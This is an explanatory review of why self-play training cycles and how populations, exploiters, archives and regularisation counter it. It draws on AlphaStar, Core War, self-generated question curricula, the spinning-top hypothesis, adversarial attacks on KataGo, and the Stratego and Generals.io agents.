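Self-play learned far faster than either method that used only past players, but it forgot more. The current agent typically lost more often than not to some old version, winning only 46% of those games. Replacing half the self-play with games against past players removed most of the forgetting but hardly changed the Elo rating, so a researcher who looked only at Elo would have seen little reason to keep old opponents.

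A second comparison added the exploiters:

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

In the last column, 50% means an even result between populations. Exploiters helped on both measures, although the Elo test may overstate their benefit somewhat. The test's opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, and agents that had trained with league exploiters were probably better prepared for those opponents.

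Human data mattered even more. The version with an Elo of 1,540 started from human play, was penalized for moving away from it, and sometimes earned rewards for following build orders from human games. Removing the build orders lowered the Elo to 1,400, and removing the penalty as well lowered it to 1,020. With no human data, it was 149. The league thus depended on strategies that people had already discovered, and on training that kept the agents from abandoning them.

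### Did AlphaStar stop cycling?

StarCraft still had many cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted one player as beating another only if it won at least 70% of their games. They found about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors trios that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Part of this difference is because there were more exploiters. But if three quarters of the saved players were exploiters, like three quarters of the learners, we would expect a ratio of only about 64 to 1 from their numbers alone, and the actual ratio was about 15,000 to 1. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

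The Nash equilibrium of all saved players gives similar evidence. Most of the weight in this mixture stayed on recent players. For example, a player that the league created on day 20 entered the mixture that day and dropped out five days later, when it was dominated by newer players. If training had been going in circles, old players would have kept their weight or regained it.

These tests use only opponents from the league. Vinyals and colleagues also trained 17 separate agents to follow particular human strategies, such as an early attack with flying units, and kept them out of the league. The main agents improved against these 17 as well, which suggests that they were not just learning to beat the opponents they trained against.

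On the game's public server, the final agents reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. The agents played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues caution that such matches don't directly test whether people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. An opponent who meets an agent once has little chance to find a weakness and practise against it, as the exploiters did in training. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player who had faced an earlier version of AlphaStar, told DeepMind that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

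### Evolving programs and language models

Old opponents also help when a language model writes the competitors. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a game in which short programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote programs and proposed changes to them, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the best.

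The researchers first evolved programs against a single fixed opponent, with a separate run for each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but each one beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, so most were specialized to beat the opponent they had evolved against.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the process in rounds, starting from 96 different human programs. In the full version, each round evolved a new program to defeat all its predecessors in a shared battle. The programs became more general over the rounds, beating or tying with more of 317 human programs they had not trained against. One of the best beat or tied with 84.5% of them.

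Increasing the number of past winners that programs faced in each round from one to ten cut the number of rock-paper-scissors trios by 77%. Yet the programs also became more general when they faced only the previous winner, as in plain self-play. They could therefore improve overall while the winners cycled, so a count of cycles alone cannot show that training has stalled.

A related problem occurs when language models train on questions they write themselves. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes questions and another learns to answer them. R-Zero penalises similar questions within a batch but does nothing to prevent repeats from earlier rounds. The share of new questions that repeated old ones, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 71% to 84% during training. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests peaked at 49.1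 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. A larger model declined much less.

Li and colleagues added a memory of past questions, penalised new questions that resembled them, and mixed some old ones back into training. They also compared questions by the reasoning needed to solve them instead of by their wording. Repetition fell from 59% to 53%, and the smaller model's score was still rising after five rounds. It had reached 52.6 by then, compared with only 49.6 without the memory. The memory is similar to an archive of past opponents, although repeating questions is not the same as cycling through strategies that beat each other in a circle.

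*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) started from a single model that wrote programming problems and then solved them, and replaced it with a population. The single model had drifted towards problems it could reliably solve, some as trivial as multiplying a number by three. The population had four "teachers" to write problems and four "students" to solve them, each a small set of extra weights attached to the same underlying model. A teacher received more reward the more often its student failed, but none if the student never solved the problem. Pairing favoured teachers and students that were evenly matched, using a version of AlphaStar's method.

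The teachers' problems became more complex, and the population did better on outside tests. Its members averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition programming problems, compared with 17.3% for the single model. Each member received as much training as the single model, so the population used more computation in total.

The students' success rate rose and fell throughout training, which Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret as an arms race between teachers and students. A cycle could produce the same pattern, so the outside tests are better evidence of progress. One teacher and one student, without a larger population, were enough to prevent the drift to easy problems and to beat the single model on most tests. The researchers conclude that separating the two roles was the main cause of the improvement.

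## How cyclic are real games, and when is plain self-play enough?

Practice makes people better at chess and Go, but not at a single round of rock-paper-scissors. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrows again towards the best strategies, where skill decides most results.

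If this is right, a mediocre agent could cycle for a long time, but the risk would be lower for a strong agent because few cycles would be possible at its level.

### How long a cycle can be

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle of the top can be extremely wide. They give every strategy a number and have it play as follows:

1. It spells out its own number in its opening moves.
2. It reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
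3. It looks up the pair in a table, known to all the strategies, that lists who should win.
4. It plays to produce that result, losing on purpose if necessary.

The table of wins and losses between strategies can have any pattern, including one cycle through all the strategies. If each player can send n bits of information while a win and a loss are both still possible, the cycle can contain 2ⁿ strategies.

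Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In these strategies, Black fills one half of the board and White the other, leaving the centre point empty. Each player has 180 points to fill and identifies its strategy by the order in which it fills them. There are more than 2^1000 possible orders. After 360 moves the board always looks the same, and Black either resigns or plays the centre point and wins, depending on which two strategies are playing. In noughts and crosses, the same method can produce any pattern of results among 47 strategies.

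These strategies are contrived, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to play them. The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that a learning agent would run into them. It does suggest that we can't prevent cycling by collecting an opponent for every possible cycle.

The top narrows to a tip, at least in games without hidden information or chance, such as Go and noughts and crosses, because a perfect player cannot belong to a cycle. Every member of a cycle loses to another member, but a perfect player who plays each side once always at least ties overall. This doesn't show how quickly the top narrows just below perfect play. For noughts and crosses, Czarnecki and colleagues recalculated the guaranteed cycle length for players that search a fixed number of moves ahead, and it fell rapidly as the search got deeper.

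### Nash clusters and the size of the population

Czarnecki and colleagues measure the width of the top by sorting strategies into Nash clusters. They compute a Nash equilibrium of the full payoff table and put the strategies it uses into the first cluster. They then remove those strategies, compute the equilibrium of the rest, and repeat until none are left.

A game with five strategies can show the spinning-top shape on a small scale. One strategy, the champion, beats all the others. Rock, paper and scissors beat one another in the usual circle, and all three beat a hopeless fifth strategy. The equilibrium of the whole game is to always play the champion. Once the champion is removed, the equilibrium is an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, and once those are removed, only the hopeless strategy remains. These three steps give clusters of sizes 1, 3 and 1.

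Strategies that always tie can also share a cluster, so cluster size doesn't measure cycling alone. When there are several equilibria, the method picks the most even one, which can make the tip look wider than it would with another equilibrium.

The five-strategy game also shows why the size of a training population can matter. Suppose that training keeps a fixed number of strategies in memory. In each round, it adds a strategy with a positive total score against the memory and drops the oldest. If several strategies qualify, it adds the weakest, on the pessimistic assumption that learning makes the smallest improvement that counts. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, these are the strategies that qualify:

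| In memory | Strategies that qualify |
|---|---|
| Rock | Paper (+1), champion (+1) |
| Rock, paper | Paper again (+1), champion (+2) |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Champion (+3) |

If the memory holds one strategy, starting with rock, training adds paper, then scissors, then rock again, and never finds the champion. If it holds two, rock and paper, a second copy of paper qualifies because it beats rock and ties with the first copy. Rock then drops out, leaving two papers, so scissors comes next and the cycle continues. When the memory holds rock, paper and scissors, each of them has a total score of zero against it, so only the champion qualifies.

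The contents of the memory matter more than its size. Training with a memory of three strategies can cycle forever if the memory holds, say, two rocks and a paper. If training never adds a strategy that is already in memory, having rock and paper there is enough to force it to add the champion.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general result for a stricter rule, under which the new strategy must beat every member of the population. If the population contains a complete Nash cluster, the new strategy must come from a higher one. A strategy from the same cluster would have to beat itself, and no strategy from a lower cluster can beat every member, because the cluster was an equilibrium when the lower strategies were still available.

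### Measuring the shape

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning-top shape in nine games: noughts and crosses, a version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3-by-3 board, Go and Quoridor each on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, and StarCraft II. They used the agents from AlphaStar's league for StarCraft II, and for each of the other games they built about 1,000 agents from standard search programs, varying the search depth and random seed. Some of these agents tried to lose, to fill in the bottom of the spinning top.

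All nine games had the expected shape. The researchers then simulated training by choosing new strategies from these agents, starting with the weakest and using the rule from the five-strategy game. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment.

In the disc game, by contrast, training cycled at every population size. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing as the strategies got stronger. A player who always divides the coins the same way is easy to beat, so strong play requires mixing many divisions. Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards, looked similar. Other games with hidden information may behave the same way, since good players there also have to be unpredictable. But these measurements treat each strategy as deterministic, and a single agent that randomises can play a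 mixture that would otherwise take a whole population.

The researchers' choice of agents may have helped produce the shape. Noughts and crosses alone has about 10^567 distinct strategies, and 1,000 search programs are a tiny, unusual sample of them. AlphaStar's agents never tried to lose, yet its league still had a narrow bottom. Czarnecki and colleagues say this is because the league trained later agents to beat the earliest ones, which never learned to defend themselves.

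Random games are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Czarnecki and colleagues gave each imaginary strategy a skill drawn from a bell curve and added random noise to every match. This again produced a spinning top, because most strategies had middling skill and therefore many near-equals to form cycles with. They present this as a simple model of real games, but it also means the shape could reflect how skill is distributed among the sampled agents, rather than anything special about games people enjoy.

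The critical population size is also of little practical use, because finding it in advance would require searching the whole game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game instead.

### Records of human play

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, applied the same method to human games from two chess websites. They sampled 120,000 games a month from Lichess, the larger site. They grouped players by rating and treated each group as one strategy. Cycling was greatest at ratings of 1300 to 1700 and declined above and below that range. In a simulation like the one above, training reached the top when the population had at least 50 members.

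Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck at ratings of 1300 to 1700 because they face so many counter-strategies there, but that range also contains most of the players. When two rating groups had no games against each other, the researchers filled the gap with the result predicted by Elo ratings, and such predictions cannot form a cycle. These gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so the method itself may have made play there look less cyclic. Each rating group also combines many people with different styles, so a cycle between groups is not the same as a cycle between ways of playing.

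*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the same shape. It also reported a cycle among three versions of a program from a single self-play run, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% over at least 100 games per pair. The 54% result is doubtful, because in 100 games between equal players, a given player would win 54 or more about a quarter of the time by luck.

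Their own program combined AlphaZero-style search with PSRO, which trains against a mixture of saved agents. An opponent they trained to exploit this program won 8% of its games, compared with 26% for one trained against a standard AlphaZero program. Training against a population may have made the program harder to exploit. But neither opponent won even half its games, so both may have been poor exploiters.

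### Strong programs with simple weaknesses

The Go program KataGo is a harder test of the idea that cycles fade at high skill levels. It learned mainly by self-play and is much stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes an attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won nearly all its games, mostly by getting KataGo to misjudge the safety of a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. Yet amateurs could easily beat the attacker, so the attacker, KataGo and human players form a cycle.

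*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on positions from the attack, alternating between training attackers and training the defender against them, and changing the type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers could still beat every defended program. The alternating defence is similar to how AlphaStar's league used exploiters, so training against exploiters does not guarantee that an agent will have no weaknesses left.

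These results are consistent with the spinning-top model. A perfect player would not lose to the attack, so KataGo is still some way from the tip. An agent can therefore beat every human player and still be in the part of the top where cycles are common. The search programs that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled would not have revealed such a cycle, because none of them had trained to exploit another.

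### Plain self-play against methods built to prevent cycling

Games with hidden information should be especially hard for plain self-play, because good play in them often has to be random. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers had long assumed that in these games, methods based on game theory would clearly beat policy gradient methods, which are general-purpose learning algorithms that directly adjust an agent's action probabilities to increase its reward.

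Rudolph and colleagues tested this assumption with their code for computing exact exploitability. The five games were liar's dice and two versions each of noughts and crosses and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They compared three policy gradient methods trained by self-play with alternatives including PSRO, a neural version of fictitious play, and a method based on counterfactual regret minimisation, which reduces a player's regret about past choices in each situation separately.

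For each method in each game, the study tested 50 combinations of settings, running each three times. It then ran each of the best five with ten new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs. None of the alternatives did better than the policy gradient methods. Fictitious play came close in a few cases. PSRO was mostly far behind, though it sometimes found an equilibrium in one version of Hex. In direct matches, where 1 is a certain win and 0 is even, the policy gradient methods beat fictitious play by 0.08 to 0.30 and PSRO by 0.27 to 0.49.

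Rudolph and colleagues give three reasons why earlier studies found policy gradients so weak. Researchers who expected these methods to fail may not have tuned them carefully, and their reliance on direct matches may have made tuning harder. The settings that work in these games also reward randomness more than is usual in single-agent problems.

They do not claim that their results are conclusive. Four of the five games are similar to each other. They tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious play, which have dozens of variants, and tuned each method around its default settings. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods were still improving at that point. PSRO has to train a new agent in every round, so a longer run might help it more than the other methods.

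### How regularisation damps a cycle

The successful methods are not quite the plain self-play of rock, paper, scissors and back to rock. The opponent is still the current agent, but the learning rule includes regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme strategies. Without it, policy gradient methods in self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically. One of the three methods, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next strategy π to maximise

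average value of π's actions − α × distance(π, ρ) − (1/η) × distance(π, current strategy)

Here ρ is a reference strategy, often one that chooses every action with equal probability. "Distance" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. α sets how strongly the agent's strategy is pulled toward ρ, and η sets how large a step the agent may take. The other two methods have similar parts, usually a bonus for randomness and a limit on the size of each update.

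Recall the player who throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The ordinary best response is to throw paper every time. If we ignore the limit on step size and use the even mixture as the reference, the best response changes with α:

| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| 1 | 33% | 37% | 30% |

With α = 1, the response is closer to the even mixture than the original strategy was, so repeated responses spiral in towards the equilibrium. With α = 0.1, the response is further away, and the agent keeps cycling. Limiting the step size solves this, because if the steps are small enough, even a weak pull towards the reference brings the agent to the equilibrium. Without any pull, small steps still spiral outwards.

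Rock-paper-scissors is a convenient example because the reference strategy, choosing every action equally often, is also the equilibrium. In most games that strategy is bad, and a constant pull towards it keeps the agent away from the equilibrium. One remedy is to weaken the pull during training. Another is to move the reference, as DeepMind did in DeepNash, its program for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see what their opponent's pieces are. According to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, DeepNash solved a version of the game that penalised moving far from a reference strategy, made the solution the new reference, and repeated the process. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site.

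### Stratego and Generals.io

A single regularised policy gradient learner reached superhuman play in Stratego in *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026), according to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026).

Straka and colleagues did the same in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid, see only the area around their territory, and try to capture the opponent's base. Their agent started from random weights and trained only against its current self. It didn't imitate human games, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. To make early wins possible, training began with the bases close together and gradually moved them apart. The learning rule included a bonus for randomness.

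After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the game's public ladder. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games, and beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier program that had used human games, extra rewards for gaining army and land, and a population of three models. It lost the other game to a connection failure.

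Czarnecki and colleagues suggested, as one explanation for why only some programs had needed populations, that search or human data lets an agent start high on the spinning top, where fewer opponents are enough. The Generals.io agent's success is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the agent had neither. But Generals.io is a much simpler game than StarCraft II, so this success doesn't show that AlphaStar could have done without the league.

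The agent that played on the ladder was not the latest version from training but a running average of the network's weights:

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × latest weights

The averaged agent covers roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. After the first few thousand rounds, it was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version in direct matches, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. By the end of training, its lead had fallen to 32 points.

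Straka and colleagues suspect that the averaged weights retain the ability to handle opponents that the latest version no longer meets. In the disc game, averaging would work perfectly, because an agent that circles the disc at a steady speed has an average position at the centre, which is the equilibrium. A neural network's play does not change in proportion to its weights, so averaging is not guaranteed to work in Generals.io. Averaging also has no effect on training, because the opponent is always the latest version. If training were cycling, averaging could hide the cycle in the final agent without stopping it.

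The agent's record against people is better evidence than a few anonymous matches would be, because its most frequent opponent, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, played it 256 times and had many chances to look for a weakness. But Straka and colleagues do not report training an opponent to exploit the agent. The claim that the Stratego program is superhuman also rests on a comparison with people, and KataGo was superhuman by that measure long before a trained attacker beat it.
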